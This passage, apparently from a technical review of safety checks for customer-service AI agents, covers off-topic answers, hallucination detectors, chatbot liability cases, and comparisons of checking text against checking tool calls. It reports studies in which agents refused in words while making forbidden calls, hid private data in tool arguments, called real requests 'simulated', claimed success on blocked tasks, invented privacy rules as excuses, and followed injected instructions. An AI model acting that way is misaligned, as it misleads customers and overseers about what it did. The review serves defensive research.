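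Lei and colleagues found that fine-tuning an agent's model made it worse at refusing off-topic questions. They trained two models on 2,000 examples, half legitimate questions with normal answers and half off-topic questions with a fixed refusal. The refusal rate on plain off-topic questions fell from 60% to 3% for Qwen-3 4B and from 94% to 54% for Gemma-3 27B. Chua and colleagues had succeeded with similar examples, but they trained classifiers that had only one task to learn and tested them on much easier material.

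### When an off-topic answer matters

Lei and colleagues argue that even a harmless off-topic answer is serious, because an operator whose agent answers a forbidden question has lost control of it and can't trust it with more complicated rules. They link this to the Air Canada case, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

The researchers' best evidence is a two-turn test in which they got the HR assistant to answer one reworded off-topic question, then asked it others. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53%. All five models tested this way refused fewer reworded questions than before, though Mistral 24B and Gemma-3 27B still refused 99% of plain ones. So one off-topic answer can make another more likely.

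The claim that off-topic answers predict other failures goes further than the evidence in OffTopicEval, which doesn't test whether models that answer off-topic questions also break refund rules. Failing an easy test doesn't always mean failing a harder one either, since Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain off-topic questions but only 22% of the disguised ones. Air Canada is also a poor example. According to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?*, the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. An airline's chatbot is supposed to answer questions about fares, so even a perfect topic limit would have allowed that answer.

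Others think off-topic use is mostly a nuisance. In March 2026, online posts claimed that Chipotle's ordering bot would write Python code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that the bot did write code, and that one developer connected it to a coding tool before Chipotle fixed the problem. But Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* quotes a Chipotle manager who called the viral post "Photoshopped" and said the bot can't code. A lawyer interviewed by Gizmodo compared this kind of use to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco, and a law professor thought it had no meaningful effect on Chipotle's costs.

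CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) takes the expense more seriously. In a passage quoted by SoylentNews, the security specialist Nik Kale estimates that an ordinary support exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for), while a coding request uses more than 2,000, roughly ten times as many. At that ratio, if one conversation in a hundred were a coding request, the shop's bill would rise by about 9%. Most businesses could tolerate that, but an automated tool that sends requests all day could cost far more. CIO also warns that the defences have drawbacks and can undermine the business case for the bot. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a commentary on CIO's article, suggests that businesses may do best to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers.

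Off-topic replies can harm a company more through embarrassment than through wasted tokens. A customer of DPD, a British delivery firm, couldn't get its chatbot to connect him to a person, so he asked it for a joke, then for a poem about a useless chatbot, and then to swear and criticise the company. It did all of this and called DPD the "worst delivery firm in the world". DPD confirmed the exchange to TIME. PYMNTS reports that one post about it got 800,000 views in 24 hours and that DPD took the chatbot down. A harm-category filter might have stopped the swearing, but the usual categories don't cover rude poems about a delivery company.

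The subject of the answer also matters. The Information found that a chatbot on the website of Glean, an AI search company, would give medical and legal advice about a guest injured at a party. Someone might act on that advice and come to harm, which is much less likely with a Python exercise. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that whether a customer could reasonably rely on an answer depends partly on what the company invited people to ask about. On that reasoning, the shop faces little risk from a wrong answer about Python. A wrong answer about whether a cracked kettle is safe to use is riskier, because the shop sold the kettle and the question sounds like one its agent should be able to answer.

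The shop can therefore treat homework requests mainly as a matter of cost. One defence CIO describes is a limit on the number of tokens in each answer. The limit doesn't depend on recognising the topic, and replies about returns rarely need to be long. The shop can then apply stricter rules to the few subjects where a wrong answer could hurt someone, such as product safety, medicine and law, and instruct the agent to pass those questions to staff.

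## Checks for hallucinated statements

An agent that stays on topic can still give a false answer. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the model's sources, such as the shop agent's promise that a customer can return her final-sale jacket. A groundedness check looks for such statements by comparing the reply with source text. Operators can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree, or translate the policy into logic so that a program can check the reply against it.

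### A groundedness check step by step

Suppose the agent writes, "Good news! You can send the jacket back within 30 days, and I can email you a label." The check first splits this into claims, each of which can be true or false on its own. It leaves out "Good news!", which makes no claim. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support agents that use tools, similarly checks only factual content, not sympathy or general coping advice.

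Splitting a reply into claims can hide an error. If the check reduces the reply to "Customers can return goods within 30 days", it drops the false part about this jacket, and the remaining claim matches the policy. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of hallucination detectors and benchmarks, therefore treats splitting as part of the detector. Two checks that split replies differently judge different claims, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

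Next, the check finds source text for each claim. A common method splits documents into passages, converts each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, and picks the passages closest in meaning to the query. The consumer-complaints chatbot in *HalluDetect* (2025) retrieves the four closest passages this way. An agent's sources also include what the user said and what the tools returned, and the check in *TEA-Bench* compares each fact with both. For the jacket, the shop's check needs the returns policy and the product record.

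A model then scores how well the sources support each claim. It can be a small model trained for this task or a general-purpose model with suitable instructions. With made-up scores from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support), the result might be:

| Claim | Source text | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| The return period is 30 days | Returns policy: customers have 30 days to return goods | 0.98 |
| This customer can return this jacket | Returns policy: no returns of final-sale goods; product record: the jacket is final sale | 0.04 |
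| The agent can email a label | Help page: the agent emails return labels on request | 0.90 |

Finally, the check applies a threshold, and at 0.5 the claim about the jacket fails. The shop also has to decide how to combine the scores. If one failed claim is enough to block a reply, the check blocks this one. If it averages the scores instead, the two true claims raise the average to 0.64 and the reply goes out.

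### How the jacket claim can get through

The check can run correctly and still pass a false claim. Suppose the shop moved the jacket to final sale this morning, but the check uses last night's copy of the product record. The reply passes because the old record supports the claim. Even with a better judge, the check would need a current copy of the record to catch the error. Belikova and Rykov distinguish support from truth for this reason. A statement can match its source and still be false, or be true without support in the source.

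In another version, the record is current, but the check doesn't retrieve the right passage. The final-sale rule is on a separate page of clearance terms, and the four passages closest to the claim all describe ordinary returns. Those passages support the claim, and the judge never receives the exception. The shop could avoid this by always attaching its whole returns policy, which is short, instead of searching it.

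The agent can also quote a rule correctly and apply it to the wrong customer. Suppose a customer bought a jacket on clearance, and the agent tells her she can return it because jackets bought at full price can be returned within 30 days. The policy supports the rule, but only her order shows that it doesn't apply to her. If the harness attaches no order, or attaches another customer's full-price order, the check can pass the reply. Mondaq lists this kind of error among the ways a chatbot can create legal trouble for a company.

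Sometimes no source covers a claim. Suppose the jacket arrives with a broken zip and the agent promises a replacement, but the policy doesn't mention faulty final-sale goods. The check finds no passage that supports or contradicts the promise, so the result depends on how the shop treats undetermined claims. If it blocks only contradicted claims, the invented promise reaches the customer. Blocking every unsupported claim would stop the promise, but also harmless true remarks, such as that denim softens with washing. The shop could apply the stricter rule only to claims about money, returns and deadlines.

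### Asking again

A model that is guessing may guess differently each time. The harness can ask the agent's model the same question ten times, group the answers by meaning and measure how evenly they spread over the groups. A common measure is semantic entropy. In its simplest form, with p as the share of answers in each group, it is:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

If all ten answers allow the return, the entropy is 0. If six allow it and four refuse, the entropy is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. The harness treats the answers as unreliable when their entropy is above a chosen threshold.

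Comparing repeated answers to the same question requires no source text, so it can help with the broken zip, where the model has nothing to rely on and may promise a replacement in one answer and refuse it in the next. It is much less useful for the original jacket reply, because if the agent's prompt contains the 30-day rule but not the jacket's final-sale status, the model may well give the same wrong answer ten times. Belikova and Rykov call consistency only an indirect proxy for factual support. The method also multiplies the number of queries to the model.

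Other detectors look for signs of error in a model's internal activity. Many need access to the model that wrote the reply, which operators of closed models don't have. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this requirement by reading the internal activity of a separate "observer" model.

### Translating the policy into logic

Another approach uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Someone, possibly with a language model's help, first writes the policy as formal rules:

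returnable = (days elapsed ≤ 30) and (not final sale)

For each reply, a model translates the agent's claims into the same terms, such as "returnable = true". The harness adds facts from its records, such as "days elapsed = 5" and "final sale = true". The solver finds that these statements can't all be true, and the check blocks the reply. If the final-sale field is missing, the solver finds that the known facts neither prove the claim nor rule it out, and the harness can then fetch the missing fact.

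The solver applies an exception in the same way every time, whereas the models in SafePyramid often applied exceptions that didn't fit the conversation. With a solver, errors arise instead when the policy and the reply are translated into a form it can check. The shop's policy gives customers 30 days but doesn't specify whether the period starts at purchase or delivery, so whoever writes the rule has to choose. If a model misreads the reply, the solver tests the wrong claim. Outdated records or another customer's order can produce wrong results from a solver, just as they can from a groundedness check, and a solver can't check claims about subjects the rules don't mention. Neither Belikova and Rykov's classification of detectors nor the benchmark results below include solver-based checks.

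### Error rates on real hallucinations

Many hallucination benchmarks contain errors that researchers planted, often by asking a language model to write a false answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared planted errors with errors that models made on their own. A detector trained on labelled examples reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where the errors are planted, but only 66% to 69% on benchmarks of natural errors. When the researchers mapped the texts by meaning, the planted errors formed a separate cluster, while the natural ones were mixed in with correct answers.

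A hallucination detector may learn the style of planted errors instead of checking facts. *PARALLAX* (2026), which evaluates 22 detection methods on six collections of text, controls for this with a detector that uses only the wording. If that detector scores well on a collection, other methods' high scores on the same collection don't show that they recognise hallucinations.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested detectors on summaries in which people had marked the errors. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Subtracting it from 100% gives the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate:

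| Detector | News and similar summaries (RAGTruth) | Meeting summaries (TofuEval) | Hard summaries (FaithBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 18% | 38% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 17% | 24% | 37% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 21% | 21% | 44% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 36% | 31% | 47% |

GPT-4o and o3-mini are general-purpose models and were given the same instructions, while the other two are smaller models trained to detect hallucinations. All four judged each summary as a whole. Random guessing would score 50%, so HHEM-2.1-Open was barely useful on FaithBench. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, the company that makes HHEM. FaithBench is deliberately hard because it uses the articles whose summaries existing detectors disagreed about most. GPT-4o and HHEM-2.1-Open were among the detectors used to pick those articles, which probably makes their results there look worse. The original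 *FaithBench* (2024) paper found balanced accuracies of only 45% to 58%, partly because it counted borderline cases as hallucinations.

Tamber and colleagues did much better on FaithBench by giving the judge nine other summaries of the same article with their human annotations. The judge then missed 74 of 396 unwanted hallucinations (19%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent summaries (13%). Few operators have annotated answers for every new question, but a shop that gets the same questions about final-sale goods every week could label some of the agent's past replies and include them in the judge's instructions.

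Splitting replies into claims didn't always help. Across four datasets, it raised the average balanced accuracy of one small detector, MiniCheck-Roberta-L, from 62.5% to 68.8%. GPT-4o did worse with separate claims (73.0%) than with whole summaries (77.4%), although its instructions also differed between the two tests. Chen and colleagues found that asking a language model to judge the answer was competitive with more elaborate detectors, so a shop can reasonably start with that method.

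A detector's reliability also depends on the type of error. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector with human labels on 50 samples of financial text. The detector missed 1.1% of overt hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13.0% of the text without any. It missed 46.6% of errors about the size of a figure and 45.7% of false claims that the text only implied. The sample is small, and the human annotators agreed only moderately about implied claims, but such claims are common in customer service. For example, a customer who reads "I've emailed your return label" will assume that the jacket is returnable, although the agent never said so.

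Statements are harder to check against long sources. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted false statements in reviews of scientific papers. Checking one such statement can require evidence from several sections of the paper. Four ready-made checkers did little better than chance at identifying which reviews contained false statements. This result is more relevant to agents that answer from long contracts or manuals than to agents that answer from a short document such as a shop's returns policy.

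Detectors also score lower when hallucinations are rare. The probe in *Grounding Probes* had an F1 of 76% on a mixed test set, but about 40% on replies from two models that hallucinated in about 10% of cases. The lower hallucination rate alone explains part of this drop. A check with a 20% miss rate and a 10% false-block rate has an F1 of 81% when 35% of replies contain a hallucination, but 59% when 10% do, because a larger share of the replies it flags are sound.

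A system that repairs hallucinations depends on the same detection step. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the detector missed 203 answers in which people had marked a hallucination, so the system never tried to repair them.

None of these benchmarks consists of replies from a shop's agent. Most of the detectors in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may do better. Still, the results show that a high score on planted errors is poor evidence that a check will work on an agent's own mistakes.

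### Empty tool results

A groundedness check assumes that the source contains information. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) examined what agents do when a tool fails without reporting an error. She built 12 simulated business tools, such as look-ups for orders, account balances and medical records, and wrote 30 routine requests for them. Every tool call returned a success code along with an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code with no data field, or a record containing only an ID. She tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models in 480 runs. The agent got stuck or made an invalid call in 84 of them, leaving 396 valid runs.

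In 56.6% of the valid runs, the agent presented the failed result as real information. The rate ranged from 50.0% for Llama 3.3 70B to 74.6% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In nearly all the other runs, the agent reported that it couldn't retrieve the data.

Singh calls these answers fabrications, but the term covers more than invented records. The main pattern was an agent reporting that no data existed when the look-up had failed, such as telling the user that there was no profile data for an ID. The label is debatable when the look-up returned an empty list, because a working database also returns one when it has no matching record. It fits better when the look-up returned an error code or an incomplete record, because the agent then had good reason to suspect a fault.

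If a shop's database fails and the look-up returns an empty list, the agent may tell a customer that she has no orders. A groundedness check would probably pass this reply, because the empty list seems to support it. Comparing ten repeated answers from the agent might also miss the error, because they could all agree. The shop needs a check on the tool's response that stops the agent when an expected field is missing. The look-up tool should also return different results for "no such order" and "the search failed", because no later check can tell which one produced an empty list.

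Singh then added a standard safety instruction to the prompt that told the agent to prioritise privacy and security and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information. The share of runs in which the agent blamed the failure on an invented policy or privacy rule rose from 0.25% (1 of 396) to 3.95% (15 of 380). The size of the increase is uncertain because the starting figure is a single case. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records and none involved financial or stock look-ups, so the shop's order tool may be less affected. But a customer told that privacy rules block her request has no reason to report a fault, and the operator may think the policy is working properly.

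Singh proposes catching these excuses by flagging a reply when the tool's data is empty or malformed and the reply contains words such as "privacy" or "not authorized". On the runs without the safety instruction, the rule raised no false alarms but missed the only invented excuse, which used different words. An operator whose real policy mentions privacy would have to adjust the word list.

### Air Canada

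In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights to Toronto. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot told him that if he had already travelled, he could still request the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to an Air Canada page stating that the airline didn't accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount within the 90 days, but didn't get it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

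Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal also rejected the argument that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, since customers have no reason to check one page against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

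A groundedness check could have caught this error by comparing the answer with the current bereavement page. The page contradicted the claim, and the answer linked to it. A check that used only an outdated internal document might have passed the answer. A solver could also have caught the error if it had been given the rule that customers must apply before they travel.

Asking the chatbot again might not have helped. Air Canada didn't explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. If it was sending a prewritten answer, it would have repeated the mistake word for word. The airline could have prevented this by comparing any prewritten answers with its policy pages whenever either changed.

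### Cursor

In April 2025, users of the coding program Cursor found that switching between computers logged them out. Those who emailed support got a reply from "Sam", an AI bot, which said that this was expected under a new login policy. No such policy existed, as Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue*. One of the emails, quoted by eWeek, described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, apologised and wrote that customers could use the program on several machines.

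A bug on slow connections appears to have caused the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reposts a report by The Register. Truell also announced that the company now labels AI replies from its support email.

A groundedness check against Cursor's real subscription terms would have found no support for the one-device rule. If the terms explicitly allowed several machines, the check would have found a contradiction. If they didn't mention devices, it would have caught the error only if it flagged policy claims that had no source. It couldn't have supplied the right answer because the bug wasn't yet known, so the reply should have gone to a person. Comparing repeated answers might have missed the error, since several customers seem to have received the same explanation. A solver would have needed a formal rule about devices, which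 a company with no device limit may never have thought to write.

### What the company is responsible for

*Moffatt* has limited force as a precedent because, as Mondaq notes, it is a Canadian small-claims decision and doesn't bind courts in the United States. But it rests on ordinary legal principles about careless and misleading statements, which don't depend on how a chatbot works. A company may be liable if a customer reasonably relied on a wrong answer and lost money, even though the answer doesn't automatically change the contract.

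A warning that automated answers may contain errors gives only partial protection. Mondaq argues that the warning counts for less when the chatbot is inside the customer's account, answers without qualification and makes it hard to reach a person. The shop's agent can look up the customer's orders and refer to her jacket by name, so she has more reason to trust it than a bot that gives opening hours on a public page.

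A company can also face legal trouble when its chatbot writes nothing false. Mondaq gives the example of a customer who writes "I dispute this transaction" and gets a polite, accurate reply, but the message never reaches the team that handles disputes. A groundedness check would pass the reply because every claim in it is true. But for electronic transfers in the United States, a customer's notice of an error can start a process the bank must follow by law, though whether a chatbot message counts as notice depends on the circumstances. The bank would need a separate check that recognises disputes in incoming messages and sends them to the right team.

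## Why checking text does not control actions

Content filters, topic classifiers and groundedness checks all check what a text says, so none of them could reliably stop the $180 refund on the wrong order. An action constraint instead checks what a tool call would change and whether the policy allows that change.

### The same words with different calls

Suppose the shop's agent writes, "I've sorted out your lamp." It may have refunded the lamp, refunded the customer's other order, or called no tool at all. A content filter that receives only the reply gives it the same score in all three cases, so no threshold can separate them. The agent can also write that a refund needs a staff member's approval and request the refund anyway.

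Checking the call alone isn't always enough either, because the same call can be authorised in one conversation and not in another. Ray (2026) tested this in *What Can Be Enforced?* with 123 pairs of records from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks for agents. Both records in a pair contained the same call and the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from text returned by a tool, which has no authority to give instructions, in the other. A judge that receives only the call can't distinguish the two records, so it does no better than chance. When the source of the instruction was included, a judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised record as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest, while one with 0.5 billion gave equal scores in every pair. An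 action check therefore needs context such as the source of the instruction, and if the check is a model, it must be capable of using that context.

### Refusing in words and making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often an agent's text and tool calls disagree. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Most requests were for something the field's rules forbid, such as the records of individual patients in a drug trial. Each request had two versions, one that named the tool to use and one that described only the goal, and both ran under three system prompts and three levels of enforcement. This produced 17,420 usable runs, including 3,887 with legitimate requests as a control.

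The benchmark scores the calls and the text separately:

- The calls are safe if the agent attempts no forbidden call, whether or not anything blocks it.
- The text is safe if the final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools' results.
- A GAP case is a run with safe text and unsafe calls.
- A leak is a run in which the agent attempts a forbidden call and the planted data appears in its final message.

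A low GAP rate isn't a sign of safety by itself, because a model that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero.

One of the system prompts told the agent to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain why it couldn't comply if a request seemed to break privacy rules. Even with this prompt, 219 of about 4,500 runs (5%) were GAP cases, including 108 on legal tasks, and every model produced some. About 35% of the runs with this prompt included a forbidden call, so GAP cases were a minority of the violations. In the other violations, the final message had no recognised refusal or included the planted data.

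The 219 cases don't all show the same behaviour. The text score uses the final message, which the agent writes after its calls have finished, so an agent that opens a confidential file and then decides not to show it gets the same score as one that claims to have refused all along. Cartagena and Teixeira accept that some cases may be of the first kind, but think this is hard to argue for the 167 with exactly one forbidden call. Yet one look-up followed by a change of mind seems to fit those cases quite well. Whether the agent changed its mind matters for a look-up, where the customer never receives the data, but wouldn't matter for a refund, because the money would already have gone.

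Some models often refused a request in text but made a forbidden tool call anyway. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals (211 of 266) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An operator who counted GPT-5.2's logged refusals as avoided violations would therefore be wrong in most cases. In some runs, GPT-5.2 also wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of private data in its message but sent the real values, such as Social Security numbers, in a tool's arguments, where a content filter that checked only the message would miss them.

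### Prompt wording and enforced rules

The system prompt strongly affected how often agents attempted forbidden calls. The table gives the share of runs with at least one attempt, excluding the control runs.

| Model | Standard prompt | With safety reminder | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
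| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |

The gap between a model's best and worst prompt ranged from 21 percentage points for Claude to 57 for GPT-5.2. A safety reminder is easy to add and helped every model, but even with it, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in more than a quarter of runs.

Much of Claude's advantage comes from calling tools less often. With the standard prompt, it called no tool in 74% of runs, and a run without calls counts as safe. In runs with at least one call, all six models attempted a forbidden call 76% to 89% of the time. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar cause. It used tools less when the prompt encouraged their use, and Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why.

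In some runs, a rule outside the model blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. Under the standard prompt, this enforcement cut leaks by between 6 points (Claude) and 31 points (GLM) compared with runs without it. Attempts differed by at most 4.5 points, which was not a detectable effect, but the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points.

The finding about attempts is weaker than it sounds because the design almost guaranteed it. Nobody told the agent that rules were active, so it could find out only when a rule blocked a call, and that attempt already made the run count as unsafe. The experiment shows that blocking can limit the damage when the model's behaviour stays the same, but not whether agents behave better after a block or when they know about the rules in advance.

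### Plain requests, adversarial requests and mock tools

In each field, five of the seven types of forbidden request used a technique for getting past a model's refusals, such as a false claim of authority, and the other two were plain requests. The published rates pool all seven types, so they don't measure how often a plain request leads to a forbidden call.

The control runs resemble ordinary use more closely, because the user asked only for permitted data. Agents still made a forbidden call in 3.8% of them. The rate was zero for Claude and 14.2% for DeepSeek, and across all models it rose from about 2% to 7.7% when the prompt encouraged tool use. In one run, the user asked DeepSeek to check a single setting. It retrieved the setting, then made a second call requesting the entire configuration, including its secrets. Cartagena and Teixeira's scoring rules count these calls as false alarms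 because the user had no bad intentions. But for an operator, fetching a company's secrets to answer a harmless question is a real mistake, and the agent's reply might not mention the secrets.

The tools were mock-ups that returned all their data without a login or permission check. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that returned sensitive data counted as a violation, whatever its arguments. The rates therefore show how often agents attempt violations when nothing else blocks them. A real database with its own permissions would reject some of these calls.

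The refusals were identified by matching fixed word patterns, which can miss unusual phrasing. GPT-5.2 classified a sample of the same messages and agreed with the patterns 97.1% of the time. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, GPT-5.2 found a refusal that the patterns had missed, so the true number of GAP cases may be slightly higher.

The researchers developed Edictum, the open-source library that runs the enforcement rules, so they have an interest in showing that agents need enforcement. The same rules also define which calls count as forbidden. The researchers have published their data and code, so others can check the scoring.

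### Requests that a model refuses in chat

A GAP case compares a model's text with its tool calls in a single run. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model that refuses a request in ordinary chat also refuses it when it has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched groups of three. The first prompt in each group is for chat without tools, the second makes the same request with tools available, and the third adds pressure or jailbreak-style wording. Fixed rules determine whether the model's call is unsafe, for example because it requests protected data or leaves out a required approval.

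Their main measure covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

divergence = chat-refused requests that led to an unsafe call ÷ all chat-refused requests

The table gives the results for 384 harmful requests per model.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, standard wording | Divergence, adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
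| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen then acted on more than twice as large a share of those requests as Llama did. The adversarial wording made little difference for three of the models, so most of the problem was present without it.

The standard wording is still very different from what a shop's customers usually write. One prompt asks the agent to "quietly pull a patient's full record" without submitting an access request. Many of the prompts with tools also name the tool to use, which the chat versions never do, so part of the difference may come from the wording rather than the tools. The models are fairly small and open-weight, and the tool calls were recorded but never run. The results are good evidence that a refusal in chat doesn't guarantee a refusal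 with tools, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to current commercial agents.

When asked for a patient's record, Gemma replied that it couldn't retrieve the record without proper authorisation and asked for the patient's ID. In the same turn, it called the record tool with a made-up ID and requested protected health information. In another run, it described its call as "simulated" and said it would not execute it, but the log contained a real request for a privileged legal file. A reader who saw only these messages would think the agent had behaved well.

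Safety instructions helped here too, but unevenly. With standard wording, they cut divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that models behave this way because safety training mostly rewards safe text, while the choice of a tool may depend on partly separate processes inside the model. Gupta and colleagues tested a related idea by measuring a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call in all five. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, almost entirely because Gemma stopped calling tools. The weaker pattern seems to be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the majority of unsafe calls in most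 models.

### Checking the text or checking the call

These experiments show that an agent's text may not match its tool calls, but they don't compare checking the text with checking the calls. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) made that comparison in *RAIL Guard* for a product from their company, Responsible AI Labs. They wrote 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration, and ran them on four models under three conditions, with 1,600 runs per condition. In the first there was no check, in the second a judge of the agent's text decided whether the call could run, and in the third a judge examined the proposed call. The judge of the call received the tool's name and risk level, the arguments, the user's request and the agent's reasoning. The table gives the share of runs in which an unsafe call went ahead.

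| Model | No check | Text only | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.8% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| Average | 10.6% | 8.1% | 7.7% |

Checking the call improved significantly on no check (p = 0.027), while checking the text did not quite reach statistical significance (p = 0.060). But the two checks differed by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.744). The test had less statistical power than 1,600 runs suggests, because each model's rates appear to come from about 250 scenarios, presumably the ones labelled unsafe. Every rate for an individual model is a multiple of 0.4%, which fits that number.

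The near tie between the two checks comes from Claude. For the other three models, the average fell from 11.5% to 10.0% with the text check and to 8.0% with the call check. The text check did much better for Claude. Verma and colleagues attribute this to Claude often refusing in text when it also declines to call a tool. That doesn't explain the improvement. A run without a call is already safe, and in the runs with no check, Claude refused in text while making an unsafe call only once. The text judge may have reacted to something else in Claude's messages, such as a description of what Claude was about to do. Whatever the cause, operators have reason to test both checks with their own models.

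Neither check was strong. When a judge examined the call itself, unsafe calls still went ahead nearly three-quarters as often as with no check. In a fourth set of runs, the agent could also revise its plan after a block, which lowered the average rate of unsafe calls going ahead to 7.1%. But in the system-administration runs, an unsafe call still went ahead 16.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% without any check. The checks did little harm, since both had a false-block rate of about 2% and agents completed roughly 70% of their tasks with or without them.

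The single GAP case in 1,600 unchecked runs is hard to reconcile with the earlier benchmark. The difference probably has more to do with the scenarios and the definition of a GAP case than with newer models being more consistent, which Verma and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. Both experiments tested GPT-5.2, which produced GAP cases in 21% of its earlier runs under the standard prompt and none here. Verma and colleagues counted a refusal only if it came at the same time as the call, while the earlier benchmark scored only the final message, written after the calls had finished. It is therefore still uncertain how often agents refuse and act at the same time, but unsafe calls without any refusal were fairly common in both experiments.

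GPT-5.3 failed the product's checks on 9.4% of its written answers, compared with 17.0% for GPT-5.2, but it ran about twice as many unsafe calls.

### A harm filter on agent violations

An operator might hope to reuse a ready-made harm filter to check actions. Ray tried this with Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's filter with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of items:

| Items | Violations caught | Permitted items blocked |
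|---|---|---|
| 60 tool calls written for the test | 85% | 9% |
| 132 AgentDojo instructions | 54% | 10% |

The violations in the second set are 35 injection goals, which are actions an attacker tries to make an agent take by hiding instructions in its data. The permitted items are 97 ordinary user requests. With so few violations, the true rate behind the 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%.

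The subject of a violation probably affects the filter's performance more than whether the violation is in text or a call, since the first set contains calls and the second contains only instructions. Ray concludes that a list of harmful content covers only some of the ways an agent can break a policy. A call that deletes a database may look dangerous to anyone, but an instruction to send a file to a particular address looks like office work unless the filter has information about whose address it is.

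### What only a text check can catch

Action constraints can't replace text checks, because an agent can do harm without calling a tool. When the shop's agent tells a customer that she can return her final-sale jacket, there is no tool call to block. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline money by making a false statement about fares.

Blocking a call can lead the agent to make a false statement. Cartagena and Teixeira noticed that some models reported success on tasks that the rules had blocked, though they haven't yet measured how often. Suppose the shop's limit stops a $250 refund and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The limit has protected the shop's money, but the agent has misled the customer. A groundedness check could catch this if the harness gave it the record of which calls had actually run. With the same record, the check could also catch Gemma's false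 claim that its request for the legal file was only simulated.

Some calls need both kinds of check because one of their arguments is a message. When the shop's agent sends an email, an action constraint can confirm that the address belongs to the customer who placed the order. But if the body promises 60 days for returns, only a check on the text will stop the email.

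## Rule-based constraints on tool calls

A fixed rule decides whether a tool call may run by testing conditions that someone wrote in advance. No model takes part in the decision, so the same call with the same facts always gets the same answer. Most rules take one of these forms:

| Form | Example | Facts the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | The shop's agent may only look up orders, issue refunds and send email | The tool's name |
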